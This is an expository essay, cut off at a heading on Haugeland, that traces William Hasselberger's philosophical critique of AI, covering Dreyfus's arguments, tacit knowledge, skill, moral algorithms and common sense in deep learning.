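# William Hasselberger's critique of artificial intelligence and its roots in Dreyfus, Heidegger, Wittgenstein and Polanyi

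## 1965–2007: Dreyfus's case against rule-based AI and neural networks

William Hasselberger is a philosopher at the Institute for Political Studies of the Universidade Católica Portuguesa in Lisbon and directs its Digital Ethics Laboratory. He works on ethics, moral psychology, phenomenology (the philosophical study of lived experience) and artificial intelligence. He argues that AI research relies on too limited an idea of human intelligence, above all of common sense and of practical wisdom, the sound judgment about how to act and live well that Aristotle called phronesis. Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017), an American philosopher who taught at MIT and later at Berkeley, published the first detailed critique of this kind. Dreyfus influenced Hasselberger, though often indirectly.

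### Written rules and learned behaviour

In the early 1960s, when Dreyfus first looked at the field, most AI was rule-based. People wrote down facts and rules, and a program applied the rules to the facts. The facts were written as symbols, and the program applied the rules according to the symbols' shapes, not their meanings. Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, gives the example of a computer that handles the symbol "dog" without any insight into dogs.

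Deep learning does not use the written rules. Engineers build a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, and feed it examples. After each batch, a procedure called backpropagation calculates how much each connection contributed to the error and adjusts its strength to reduce the error. After enough training, the network can sort photographs or continue sentences, yet nobody can point to a line in it that states the rule for recognizing a cat. Today's language models are networks of this kind. They run on digital computers, as the older programs did, so the titles of Dreyfus's books are slightly misleading, since his best arguments are about a way of programming rather than the hardware.

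According to Brey, students at MIT told Dreyfus that the computer had made his courses on knowledge and perception obsolete. His brother Stuart worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation where Allen Newell and Herbert Simon led work on AI, and RAND hired Dreyfus to assess that work. RAND published his assessment despite objections from Newell and Simon.

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) began with predictions that Simon had made in 1957, among them that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Eight years later, the best-known chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice. Dreyfus found that work on problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had also succeeded quickly with easy cases and then stalled. He attributed this to three human abilities that programs lacked: keeping most of a situation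 at the fringe of consciousness, telling the essential from the inessential without trying everything, and tolerating ambiguity until the task requires resolving it. A program that handles only discrete, unambiguous items has to go through alternatives one by one instead. He thought researchers overlooked this difference because they assumed that human thinking also proceeds by discrete operations, which he called the "associationist assumption".

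### The four assumptions

Seven years later Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, replaced that single assumption with four.

The biological assumption is that the brain works by on/off switches, since a neuron either fires or does not. Dreyfus treated this as a factual claim and thought the evidence was against it. John von Neumann, one of the inventors of the modern computer, had already suggested that the rate of firing carries the message, which would make the brain at least partly an analogue device, working with continuous quantities. Dreyfus added that even a brain made of switches might be a large array of randomly connected neurons, like the "perceptrons" that some researchers were then building. Such an array follows no program of rules, so the biological assumption would not support rule-based AI even if it were true.

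The psychological assumption, which concerns the mind rather than the brain, is that the mind processes information by formal rules, whether or not the thinker notices. Newell and Simon found some evidence for this by comparing the steps people reported taking to solve a problem with the steps of a program. The match was partial, holding for one person's performance after adjustments and with five exceptions, which they acknowledged. Where the program took a step that the person had not reported, they supposed that the person had taken it unconsciously. Dreyfus objected that evidence of this sort counts only for someone who already accepts the hypothesis.

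A more cautious researcher can drop every claim about what goes on inside people. On the epistemological assumption, someone can in principle write rules for whatever people do in an orderly way, and a computer can use those rules to reproduce the behaviour. A cyclist stays upright by winding along curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists do not follow this formula, but it describes what they manage to do. Dreyfus saw that this version is harder to attack, and he went after the two sciences that seemed to support it. Physics has laws for the movements of a body, but writing one's name is not always signing, and AI needs rules for the signing. Linguists such as Noam Chomsky had found rules for which sentences are grammatical, and had done it by setting aside how people use a sentence on a given occasion. The use is what AI has to reproduce. Someone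 who hears "The idea is in the pen" during a talk about promising authors finds it odd and gets the point anyway, while a program with rules about what fits into pens can only reject the sentence or guess. (Language models now cope with such sentences, and they do it without a list of rules about pens. That supports Dreyfus's diagnosis and undercuts his pessimism.)

The fourth assumption is that everything that matters for intelligent behaviour consists of facts that are independent of each other and of any situation. Dreyfus called this assumption ontological because it concerns what exists, and he thought it the deepest of the four because rules need something fixed to apply to. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had proposed treating "being at home" as a state of affairs at an instant. But a list of the positions of bodies can't determine whether someone is at home. A man in his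 backyard is at home without being in his house, and a man who has bought a house but not yet moved his furniture in can stand in the living room without being at home.

### The relevance problem at the racetrack

Even if we grant McCarthy his independent facts, a program still needs a way to select which ones to use. Dreyfus illustrated this problem with the example of betting on a horse, which he introduced in 1965 and developed in 1972 with additions from the philosopher Charles Taylor.

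A bettor starts from the horse's age, the jockey, past performance and the competition. Dreyfus granted that a machine using only these facts might do better than an average handicapper. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and such facts occasionally decide the race. Human bettors don't know every such fact either, but they can see that one matters if they come across it.

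Giving the machine more knowledge leaves it with the problem of finding the facts that are relevant. In Taylor's version, the jockey's mother died yesterday, and the machine has stored the fact that people often do less than their best after a bereavement. Nobody can be expected to have tagged that fact with "horse racing", since it bears on an endless number of other things. A keyword search for "jockey", "man" and "horse" will bring up irrelevant facts, including everything on file about centaurs. The machine could test every fact for its effect on the race, but it would never finish. If it skips whole classes of facts to save time, it will sometimes miss a relevant one.

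So the programmer writes a rule to mark a horse down when its jockey has lost a parent. The rule works for some jockeys but not others (Taylor's bettor happens to know that this one is very susceptible), so the program needs a second rule for when to apply the first. The second rule will also have exceptions and require a third. Having the program first identify the kind of situation it is in doesn't solve the problem, because it must do so by the situation's features, and the number of insects in the room is a feature too. Only a wider context, such as social life in general, makes the insects irrelevant, and the program must then recognize that context as well. The widest context is human life, which people are simply in, without recognizing it from a set of features.

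Dreyfus argued that the result is a contradiction. There must always be a broader context, or nothing would separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones, but there must also be a last context that needs no interpretation, or the process could never begin. Since people do place bets, something must stop the regress for them, and Dreyfus's answer is that it stops in a practice. The bettor knows from living among people what it is to strain to win and how the effort can fail. He reads the obituaries as someone who wants to pick a winner, so the death of the jockey's mother stands out, and he never has to rule out irrelevant facts such as the jockey's second cousin becoming dogcatcher in another city.

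This is a good argument against any system that must determine relevance by applying explicit rules to context-free facts, but it does not prove that no machine could have common sense. Dreyfus knew the argument was limited in this way. He considered a machine that would start with a few fixed reflexes, as a baby does, and learn the rest, and he allowed that this "might be a way out". But he noted that nobody in AI was then attempting it, and that nobody could explain how a child gets from fixed responses to a flexible grasp of situations.

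### Wittgenstein on rules, Heidegger on equipment

The regress of rules comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951), who asked in his later work how anyone knows what a rule requires in a new case. If the answer is always a further rule for interpreting the first, nobody could follow a rule. Dreyfus took this as a reduction to absurdity of the idea that all orderly behaviour follows rules. He also noticed that AI researchers have to accept part of this argument, because they too need a level at which rules apply without further interpretation. They put that level at the bottom, in data so simple that it needs no interpretation, such as the holes in a punched card, while Wittgenstein put it in what people do. People who share what he called a form of life can add as many rules as a task requires and then carry on without more. Traffic regulations, for example, permit some actions and forbid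 others, but they do not prescribe every movement of every driver, and nobody knows what a complete set would look like.

To explain what people do where rules no longer suffice, Dreyfus turned to Martin Heidegger (1889–1976), whose *Being and Time* (1927) describes everyday life as a matter of dealing with equipment. One of Heidegger's examples is the directional signal on a car. In his view, the signal is what it is only through its place among vehicles, traffic rules, other drivers and their purposes in being on the road. People on their way somewhere encounter it directly as a signal and give way, whereas on the traditional picture they first perceive an object of a certain shape and colour and then attach a meaning to it. Dreyfus uses the word "situation" to mean surroundings that already matter to someone who has something to do. People in a situation therefore do not start with a collection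 of neutral facts and pick out the relevant ones.

### Bodies and needs

Why should the world come ready-sorted for people and not for a computer? Dreyfus's answer is that people have bodies and need things.

Dreyfus drew on two phenomenologists, Edmund Husserl and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, for his account of the body. Someone who reaches for a glass of water and gets milk by mistake tastes neither for a moment. The mouthful makes no sense until he recognizes it as milk, and only then can he tell whether it is sour. On this account, people perceive by anticipating a whole and using it to make sense of the details, while a program builds the whole from the details. Skill works similarly. A blind man using a cane attends to the things he touches with it and stops noticing the pressure in his palm. Dreyfus supposed that people build up such skills by thrashing about until something works and then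 repeating it, without using geometry.

Dreyfus, following the philosopher Samuel Todes, argued that human needs differ from a list of weighted goals that a programmer might give a machine. Needs start as restlessness, and people discover what they needed when something satisfies them. A man who falls in love, for example, did not need that particular woman beforehand, but afterwards he cannot help seeing his earlier life as lacking her. Goals on a list must also be specific, and the program checks them at intervals, whereas a person's concerns affect everything he notices.

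From this Dreyfus concluded that a machine that passes through a series of determinate states could not have open needs of this kind. The inference is weak, because he accepted that human needs are open even though human bodies obey physical laws, and it is hard to see why determinate states should rule out such needs in a machine.

### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who ran the MIT laboratory with Marvin Minsky, had already called such reasoning a pun on the word "determinate". His long, angry memo *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) answered Dreyfus's 1965 report and a 1967 article. Papert compared Dreyfus unfavourably with his own maiden Aunt Agatha, who he said held the same opinions about computers but at least gave her honest reasons. The memo came out four years before Dreyfus's book, so comparing the two shows which of Papert's points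 Dreyfus accepted. Dreyfus certainly read Papert's criticism, since he thanks him in the acknowledgments, among others, for making the book harder to dismiss.

Papert complained that Dreyfus declared a problem unsolvable whenever one algorithm failed, for instance by writing as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry. This was fair, and by 1972 Dreyfus had conceded that better storage techniques might some day bring any fact within reach. By then his argument was about how a program could tell that the fact was relevant. Papert's complaint does not apply to that argument, since the regress does not depend on any particular algorithm. Papert also objected to loose talk of people's "infinite" abilities. In 1965 Dreyfus had quoted with approval Descartes's argument that a machine has a limited number of states and so must fail in some situation that a person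 could handle. In 1972 he admitted that, given the number of states in a modern computer, it was no longer clear what the argument proved.

Papert's best point is about size. Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what one with a million times the capacity could do. His 1972 book does not fix this. Its only figure for computing power is a physical limit of 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram of matter, which does not help in judging the next few machines. The omission weakened his account of chess, which he had classed as formalizable in principle but intractable in practice, because more computing power can change what is tractable in practice. Papert reported that a program had beaten Dreyfus himself while his paper was in press, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, in large part by searching enormous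 numbers of positions.

Papert was too confident in denying that the field was stagnating. Minsky himself conceded in 1968 that existing programs would bog down as their files of information grew. In 1972 the mathematician Sir James Lighthill reviewed AI and found that no part of it had produced the impact its founders had promised.

Papert's remaining objection was that introspection does not tell an engineer how a machine must work, and tells us little even about the brain. This seems right, and Dreyfus came close to agreeing. He wrote that description alone cannot answer someone who insists that a formal theory must exist; one has to show that the demand fails on its own terms. He tries to show this with the regress of rules. He has no comparable argument about the body and needs, only descriptions, so Papert's objection weakens that part of his case.

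### Networks that learn

Papert also contributed to the decline of neural network research. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), the Dreyfus brothers described AI as a contest between two programmes that both began in the 1950s. Newell and Simon held that minds and computers are both systems for manipulating symbols. Frank Rosenblatt wanted to build a network of artificial neurons that would learn to tell patterns apart without anyone first working out what distinguishes them. By 1956 his perceptron could do this with simple patterns. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved that a single-layer network cannot compute certain simple functions, such as whether the number of lit points is odd or even, without becoming impractically large. The proof was correct but did not apply to networks with more layers, about which they offered only an "intuitive judgment"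 that the extension was sterile. Most of the field considered the matter settled, and Rosenblatt lost his funding. The Dreyfus brothers attributed this partly to the early successes of symbolic AI and partly to a philosophical assumption, as old as Plato, that understanding anything requires a theory of it.

By the time they wrote, backpropagation had brought multilayer networks back, and Hubert Dreyfus had reason to be pleased. A trained network maps a pattern to a response, and its past examples influence the response through the strengths of the connections. It looks up no rules, so it needs no further rules for applying them, and the regress does not start. The units between input and output do not have to stand for features that a person would recognize. The approach therefore requires neither the epistemological nor the ontological assumption.

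But a network must generalize by responding to new cases as it did to old cases of the same type, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus asked what "the same type" means. Any finite set of examples fits many types. The number series in intelligence tests, for example, can all continue in more than one way, and there is a right answer only because most people share a sense of what is reasonable. When a network gives an unexpected response, one can equally say that it failed to generalize or that it had learned a different type all along. Its designers can restrict the types in advance, but the network then depends on their sense of what is reasonable, which does not help it in contexts they did not plan for. The problem is Wittgenstein's question about how to go on in the same way, applied to examples instead of rules. The brothers thought that a network would generalize as people do only if it closely resembled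 people. In their view, it might need the size and initial wiring of a human brain, and it would need human desires and emotions and a body that can move and be harmed.

The regress argument is meant to show that a rule-based method cannot work at any scale, whereas the doubt about networks is a forecast. That forecast does not rule out that a network could learn human ways of sorting things from a very large record of what people have said and done. In 1988 nobody had the data or the computers to find out.

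Dreyfus held to the forecast. In 1992 he reissued his book as *What Computers Still Can't Do*, with a new introduction that treated rule-based AI as a research programme in decline and challenged neural networks, including those that learn from rewards, on generalization. *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007) turned to researchers who had tried to build on Heidegger's ideas or similar ones. Rodney Brooks at MIT had built robots that keep no inner model of the world and react directly to what their sensors register. Dreyfus welcomed the loss of the model but objected that the robots react only to a fixed set of features, so nothing new can become relevant to them. Researchers knew a version of this as the frame problem, which is how to work out which stored facts a change in the world affects. Dreyfus wrote that a properly Heideggerian AI "shows why [the frame problem] doesn't occur",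 a line quoted in *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* (Crease, 2019).

The nearest thing Dreyfus could find was the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of how a rabbit's brain responds to smells, in which the animal's needs and past experience shape what a smell means to it. Dreyfus argued that even a computer model along these lines would need a detailed description of a body and motives like ours before anything in our world could be significant for it, and he thought there was no chance of that happening.

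## 2012–2019: Hasselberger on skill and tacit knowledge, and his quarrel with Dreyfus

Hasselberger came to AI from the philosophy of action, the study of what makes something a person's own action and not just an event in her body. His 2012 doctorate at the University of Virginia was on the ideals of agency, according to Universidade Católica Portuguesa, whose page *William Hasselberger* lists nothing on AI before 2019. In between, he wrote about skill and argued against Dreyfus's view of it.

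### Polanyi and Ryle

The title of Hasselberger's 2017 paper, "Knowing More than We Can Tell", echoes Michael Polanyi (1891–1976), a Hungarian-born chemist turned philosopher who built a theory of knowledge on the observation that people can know more than they can tell. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. Most people, for example, can pick a friend's face out of a crowd but can't say which features they go by.

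He explained it by distinguishing what a person attends to from what she relies on. A pianist attends to the music and relies on what her fingers are doing. If she switches her attention to her fingers, she is likely to stumble, because their movements lose the meaning they had as part of the music. Polanyi concluded that people can tell what they attend to, but are unsure or ignorant of whatever they know only by relying on it. In his essay *Logic of Tacit Inference* he called the thing relied on "proximal" and the thing attended to "distal", and held that tacit knowing always runs from proximal to distal. The two can be different objects, like the blind man's cane and the kerb, or the same things seen in two ways. A scientist who discovers a theory goes from seeing observations singly to seeing them as a coherent whole, so Polanyi thought that science depends on tacit knowledge too.

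Nobody can rely on a thing and study it at the same moment, which may be enough to explain why experts describe their own skills badly. It doesn't follow that the skills have no description. Polanyi himself supplied the formula for cyclists that Dreyfus used in 1972. (A machine might also pick up tacit knowledge from examples without anyone describing it, an objection that became pressing with deep learning.)

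The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had drawn a related distinction in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. Ryle was attacking the idea that a person who acts intelligently first consults a truth about how to act and then applies it. People can also consult truths well or badly, and if doing it well meant consulting a further truth, nobody could ever start. This difficulty is closely related to the regress of rules. So Ryle located the intelligence in how the person acts, for example in her readiness to notice and correct a slip.

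Ryle contrasted skills with habits, which he thought people exercise automatically. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting automatically*, objects that "automatically" has two uses. It can explain how someone succeeds without paying heed to what she is doing, or why she goes wrong, as when someone writes last year's date in January. Ryle's contrast works only if we don't separate these uses. Löwenstein, in *Know-how as Competence*, reads Ryle as saying that know-how is an ability to do something well, guided by an understanding of what doing it well takes. That reading leaves open what the understanding consists of when the person isn't thinking about what she does.

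### A sailor, a gust and three answers

Hasselberger took up this question in *Knowing More than We Can Tell* (2017), which starts from "skill models" of virtue. These models compare virtues with skills such as carpentry, sailing and musicianship. People acquire both through experience, and in doing so learn how to act well in particular circumstances, which nobody can reduce to a set of rules. But the comparison has limits. According to *Skill and Virtue after 'Know-How'*, a Cambridge dissertation, Ryle was interested in know-how partly because he hoped that virtue was a kind of skill, but he gave up that hope when he came to think that virtue requires a kind of care that skill does not. A carpenter can botch a joint on purpose without being any less skilled, whereas deliberate cruelty shows a lack of kindness.

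Skilled and virtuous people often act well without deliberating, which is puzzling. If nothing is going on in their minds, it is hard to see how their actions express knowledge rather than just being lucky reflexes. But if something is going on, it is hard to say what, since they don't notice themselves thinking.

Suppose a woman is sailing a small boat with a nervous boy aboard. She sees a dark patch on the water upwind, lets the sail out a little before the gust arrives, and keeps talking to the boy. In a race she would have kept the sail in longer and let the boat lean.

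Julia Annas, a philosopher who works on ancient ethics and wrote the chapter "Practical Expertise" in Bengson and Moffett's *Knowing How* (2011), holds that a skill differs from a mere knack because the skilled person can explain what she does. A learner has to understand why her teacher does things, or she will only copy them. An expert no longer rehearses the reasons, but they still shape what she does and she can recall them. The sailor, for example, can explain that she let out the sail because a gust was coming and the boy was frightened.

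Hasselberger calls this account intellectualist. The account is right that the sailor can say something true about why she acted, but her reasons don't include how far to let out the sail or exactly when. If pressed, she would probably say "about that much" and show it with her hand. A beginner could memorize everything she says and still capsize. The account also leaves the puzzle unsolved, because Annas still has to explain how a reason shapes an action when nobody has it in mind.

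Dreyfus thought skilled action need not involve a reason. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described five stages in learning a skill. A novice driver changes gear at the speed her instructor specified. After some practice, she also goes by the sound of the engine. A competent driver chooses a goal and a plan, and worries about whether the plan will work. A proficient driver sees at once what sort of situation she is in, but still has to decide what to do. An expert just does what normally works. Dreyfus called this absorbed coping, in which the expert responds directly to her surroundings. She feels a tension when something is off and moves to relieve it, much as a museum visitor steps back from a large painting until the distance feels right.

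The brothers also ran an experiment in which Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, added up numbers he heard at about one per second while playing at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan still did better than his opponent. This suggests that he wasn't calculating sequences of moves, but he may still have understood a threat to his queen as a threat.

On Dreyfus's account, the sailor's hand responds directly to the dark patch and the pull of the rope, as it has to similar patches and pulls before, and whatever she says about it later is a reconstruction. This fits how fluent action feels, but it doesn't as easily explain how she responds to the boy. His fear gives her a reason to keep the boat flat, and the same reason might lead her to lower her voice or head home early. Dreyfus could answer that she has sailed with frightened passengers before and that they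 prompt a response of their own. But a response connected to so much else she does begins to look like understanding. The difficulty is worse in ethics, to which the brothers extended their five stages, because people expect a kind person to have some idea of what was kind about what she did.

Absorbed coping is also an awkward doctrine for a critic of AI. The Dreyfus brothers described intuition as understanding that comes effortlessly when a person sees similarities with earlier experiences, which is close to a description of a trained neural network. If expert action is as mindless as Dreyfus said, it is hard to say what a network lacks apart from needs and a body.

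Hasselberger wants to keep what is true in both views. He distinguishes propositional knowledge, which people can state, from a broader conceptual understanding at work in skilled action itself, and he draws on Wittgenstein's remarks about what people discern before they reflect. In one remark that fits this description, Wittgenstein compares knowing the height of Mont Blanc with knowing how a clarinet sounds. It would be strange to know the height and be unable to say it, but a person can easily know the sound without being able to describe it. In another, he observes that some people are better than others at judging whether an expression of feeling is genuine. They learn this from experience and the occasional tip, and they rely partly on subtle differences in glance and tone that they could not list.

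On a view like this, the sailor sees the patch as a gust that she has to meet, and she sees that the boy is frightened. She lets out the sail without first reasoning about what she sees, but she could not see it that way without understanding something about wind, boats and children. She can put part of this understanding into words and show some of the rest, for instance by correcting a pupil's hand. Something similar is true of a dinner guest who notices that a joke is humiliating someone and changes the subject. Hasselberger finds the same continuity between practical understanding and the appreciation of value in ethics and in other skills, and he thinks there are important limits to how articulate people can be about either. Hasselberger and the philosopher Micah Lott (2023) return to the point in *Where lies the grail*, where they write that even someone who acts fluently has a tacit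 sense of her situation, which shows in what she notices and ignores.

It is unclear what makes such understanding conceptual if the person can't state it. If "conceptual" covers everything a skilled person can discern, Dreyfus could accept the word without changing the rest of his view. A better answer is that the sailor can use the same understanding elsewhere, which a reflex would not let her do. She can criticize another crew, plan tomorrow's trip around the boy's nerves, or realize that she let out too much sail this time.

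### Mind in the movement

In *Propositional attitudes and embodied skills in the philosophy of action* (2018), Hasselberger criticized a popular view that he calls propositionalism. On this view, an intentional action is a bodily movement caused and made reasonable by certain inner states, such as beliefs and desires. *Motor intentions and non-observational knowledge of action* gives a blunt version, the "standard story", in which the movement is intrinsically mindless and counts as an action because an intention caused it in the right way. On this story, the sailor's hand moves as it might in a spasm, and the difference is what caused the movement.

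Hasselberger objects to the assumption that everything mental about an action belongs to inner states and so can always be separated from what the body does. Following Ryle and Wittgenstein, among others, he argues that mind can be part of the bodily action itself, as the exercise of embodied practical understanding. Ryle's example was a clown who trips on purpose. The audience admires the skill in the tripping, and Ryle saw no need for a second, hidden performance behind it.

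Hasselberger argues from the details of skilled actions. The sailor lets the rope run, feels the load change and checks the rope, and an intention to "let out the sail" includes none of this. Markos Valaris raised a similar difficulty in 2015, arguing that people know what they are doing in finer detail than such an intention could account for. He concluded that the standard story should be abandoned. Its defenders can answer by adding finer intentions that specify the movements. If that works, the details alone don't refute the standard story, and Hasselberger also needs his stronger claim that the understanding can't be separated from the movement.

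Like Hasselberger, Dreyfus rejected the picture of a mind that sits behind the body and issues instructions. But Dreyfus concluded that absorbed action contains no thought, whereas Hasselberger concludes that the thought is in the action.

### McDowell, and two replies

John McDowell, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, had already defended a position close to Hasselberger's against Dreyfus. In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell argued that people's concepts are involved in what they perceive, before they make any judgment about it. Dreyfus attacked this as "the Myth of the Mental" in a 2005 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, and the two argued in print for years afterward. One of Dreyfus's examples was Chuck Knoblauch, a New York Yankees second baseman who began to think about his throws to first base and lost the ability to make the easy ones, though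 he could still make difficult throws that left him no time to think. Dreyfus took this as evidence that thinking disrupts skill. McDowell replied that the case shows what happens when a player's thinking becomes detached from the action and he tries to supervise it, and that it cannot show that his good throws involved no thought.

McDowell has the stronger argument in this exchange. Polanyi's distinction explains what went wrong with Knoblauch's throws, since he was attending to his arm when he should have been relying on it. This explanation doesn't require his good throws to have been free of concepts.

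McDowell had also argued in "Virtue and Reason" (1979), drawing on Wittgenstein's discussion of rules, that nobody can codify what a virtuous person knows. He and Hasselberger therefore agree on a good deal and differ mostly in emphasis. McDowell stresses that a person can put whatever she perceives into words, if only by pointing and saying "like that", while Hasselberger stresses how much remains unsaid.

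Philosophers on Dreyfus's side can reply that habits explain what Hasselberger thinks requires concepts. In their view, a trained disposition can select an action, start it and regulate it as conditions change, without representing any facts or rules. The sailor would then allow for the boy because her habits have become sensitive to him too. This is a serious reply, because it is hard to point to anything she does in the boat that such habits couldn't produce. Hasselberger would have to appeal to what she can do with her understanding afterwards, when she teaches or criticizes, and a defender of Dreyfus will say that this is a different ability, which she uses when she is no longer absorbed.

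Intellectualists about skill have the opposite complaint. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how to do something is a case of knowing a truth. The sailor knows, of a certain way of letting out the sail, that it is a way for her to do it. She need not be able to describe it, as long as she thinks of it in the practical manner of someone who can use it. If this is correct, her difficulty in finding words does not show that her understanding goes beyond propositions, and Hasselberger was wrong to equate the propositional with the sayable. Annas's intellectualism is more demanding, since she does ask for articulate reasons. The weak point in Stanley and Williamson's account is the "practical manner". If thinking of a way of sailing in this manner just means being able to sail that way, they have assumed the ability they set out to explain.

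### Moral algorithms

Hasselberger first applied these ideas to AI in 2019. In May he gave a talk titled *Ethics Beyond Computation* at the University of Virginia, and an essay of the same name appeared that winter in *Persons Without Qualities* (2019), an issue of the journal *Social Research* about algorithms and AI. The essay criticizes "morality algorithms", which are written to codify moral norms. His example is the "death algorithm" of self-driving cars, which is supposed to determine whom a car should hit when it can't avoid hitting someone. Researchers had recently surveyed people in 233 countries on this question, as Prospect (2018) reported.

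Hasselberger asks whether an algorithm can capture the structure of moral judgment. He argues that many of the "inputs" are not quantifiable, including the relevant features of the situation, its context and the proper criterion for judging it. The car survey, for example, described each crash by a short list of features, such as the number and ages of the possible victims, and asked people to choose. The researchers had already used moral judgment to decide which features might count. The dinner guest has no such list, so she faces the relevance problem in a moral setting and has to see for herself that the joke matters and the spilled wine doesn't.

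He also asks whether people should rely on algorithms to help them make decisions. He contrasts doing something by formula with doing it because one understands what is good, worthwhile or justified. This argument could succeed even if the one about inputs failed, because a person who simply obeyed a program that was always right would still not understand why its answers were right.

Hasselberger describes his perspective in the essay as Aristotelian, and he names neither Dreyfus nor Wittgenstein in his summary. Another contributor to the issue builds openly on Dreyfus and concludes that only machines capable of "empathic attunement" could count as ethical. Given Hasselberger's 2017 quarrel with Dreyfus, Aristotle suits him better. Hasselberger argues that people should act from an understanding of what is good, and Aristotle thinks that good action involves understanding. Dreyfus's idea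 of absorbed coping offers little support for that argument.

Groff and Symons (2023) also turn to Aristotle to find the limits of "artificial wisdom", because full moral virtue as he conceived it can't straightforwardly be reduced to an algorithm. They grant that a Platonic or existentialist account would serve the same purpose. The conclusion therefore depends on the choice of moral theory, though not on Aristotle's alone. Someone who thinks morality consists in adding up benefits and harms will agree that the inputs are hard to measure but deny that they are unquantifiable.

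Another objection is practical, because a car about to crash will do something, and a crude but considered rule may be better than none. The argument about inputs does not rule this out. The writer in *Prospect* also believed that there is no algorithm for ethics, but accepted that people will have to write some anyway, as imperfect proxies for human judgment.

Stenseke, like Hasselberger, starts from virtue, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that engineers should develop moral machines from the bottom up. If such a machine learned its responses from cases, nobody would need to codify the norms first, and Hasselberger's argument about codifying them would be much weaker. But the machine would still have to meet his demand that whoever acts well should understand what is good about the action.

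## 2021–2023: The critique restated for deep learning

Hasselberger's 2019 critique was about moral rules that people had to write. *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, which The New Atlantis published in summer 2021, turns to systems that learn. The essay reviews *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* by Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur. Hasselberger finds much of the book persuasive, and he develops his own view by explaining why he thinks Larson doesn't take his argument far enough.

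### The mug and the wind

Larson classifies AI by the kind of inference it uses. Rule-based AI works by deduction, drawing conclusions that follow strictly from its rules. Machine learning works by induction, generalizing from many examples. People also use a third kind, which the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abduction, when they leap to a hypothesis that would explain something puzzling. In one of Larson's examples, a story by Edgar Allan Poe, the police cannot make sense of two murders in which the killer left the money and stuffed one body up a chimney. The detective guesses that the killer was an orangutan. Larson argues that nobody knows how to program such leaps, and that people make them constantly, even to understand ordinary speech.

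Hasselberger begins with the coffee mug on his desk. He knows that it will break if he drops it from the window but not if he drops it on the carpet, that it would hold a handful of batteries, that his wife would not want it for her birthday, and that it took no part in the French Revolution. Most of this had never crossed his mind before he wrote the essay, and an engineer who tried to write it all down for a machine would never finish. When wind from the window ruffles his papers, all that matters about the mug is that it can serve as a paperweight, and he does not consider the crumbs on the table. Hasselberger describes common sense as the ability to pick out what matters as a situation changes, ignore the rest, and respond using background knowledge and bodily skill.

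The mug example raises the same relevance problem as Dreyfus's racehorse example. Hasselberger also quotes, from Larson, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's remark that the number of facts people know is in a "pregnant" sense infinite, and cites Wittgenstein's remark that people overlook the most important aspects of things because they always have them in view. Dreyfus (1992) uses both remarks in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, within a few pages of the racehorse example. Hasselberger may have found the Wittgenstein remark there, but it is famous and he had worked on Wittgenstein for years, so the overlap is weak evidence that he did.

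The mug example works best against an engineer who tries to list an object's uses. Deep learning doesn't need such a list. A network might learn what people do about loose papers in a wind from enough text or video, without anyone having labeled mugs as paperweights. Hasselberger, following Larson, reports that deep learning had not made much progress with common sense. That was reasonable in 2021, but it doesn't show that deep learning can't make progress. To show that, he needs a different argument, which he finds in his disagreement with Larson.

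### Conversation and *Othello*

Hasselberger objects that abduction is still a search for the right answer. Even if no current system can do detective work, a programmer can define success and train a system to achieve it. Much of ordinary life has no goal that can be defined in advance, including keeping a journal, playing pretend with one's children, starting a friendship and, above all, conversation. Two people might start talking in an elevator to pass the time, discover a shared interest, and by the end of the hall be discussing something neither expected. They could not have stated their objective at the start because they didn't have it yet.

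He thinks this is why it is hard for a machine to pass a proper version of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must tell which is which. The chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled a third of the judges at a Royal Society event in 2014, but the conversations lasted five minutes and the chatbot posed as an unruly Ukrainian teenager writing in a second language.

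Hasselberger is right about conversation, but that doesn't mean a machine can't learn it from a fixed objective. Engineers train language models on a well-defined objective, predicting the next piece of text, and the models acquire much of their ability to follow a conversation in new directions as a by-product. OpenAI had already trained GPT-3, which Hasselberger mentions, this way.

Hasselberger's argument from thick concepts is harder to answer. To follow *Othello*, a reader has to see that Othello loves Desdemona, or believes he does, that Iago manipulates him out of bitterness and jealousy, and that Othello's grief at the end is for something he cannot replace. Love, jealousy and betrayal are thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. Calling an act a betrayal, for example, both says what happened and condemns it. Hasselberger thinks that a reader without such concepts would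 find only a series of words and events in the play, not a story.

Hasselberger gives two reasons why a system couldn't acquire the concepts of love and betrayal by learning to sort examples of them correctly. First, people know what love and betrayal are partly "from the 'inside'", because these things affect their own lives, and nobody who lacked all sense of that could fully learn what the words mean. Second, people understand such concepts more or less deeply. They can ask whether Othello really loves Desdemona or is infatuated, and whether anyone can be as certain of another person's heart as he wants to be. Neither more data nor the discovery of a hidden fact would settle these questions.

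The point about depth can also support the case for machine understanding. If understanding comes in degrees, a machine might have a shallow understanding of betrayal and improve on it. In *Machine understanding*, a review of the research, Chen, Grimm and colleagues write that language models appear to have some understanding of language. So Hasselberger's argument depends mainly on the point about knowing from the inside, for which he draws on John Haugeland.

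### Haugeland

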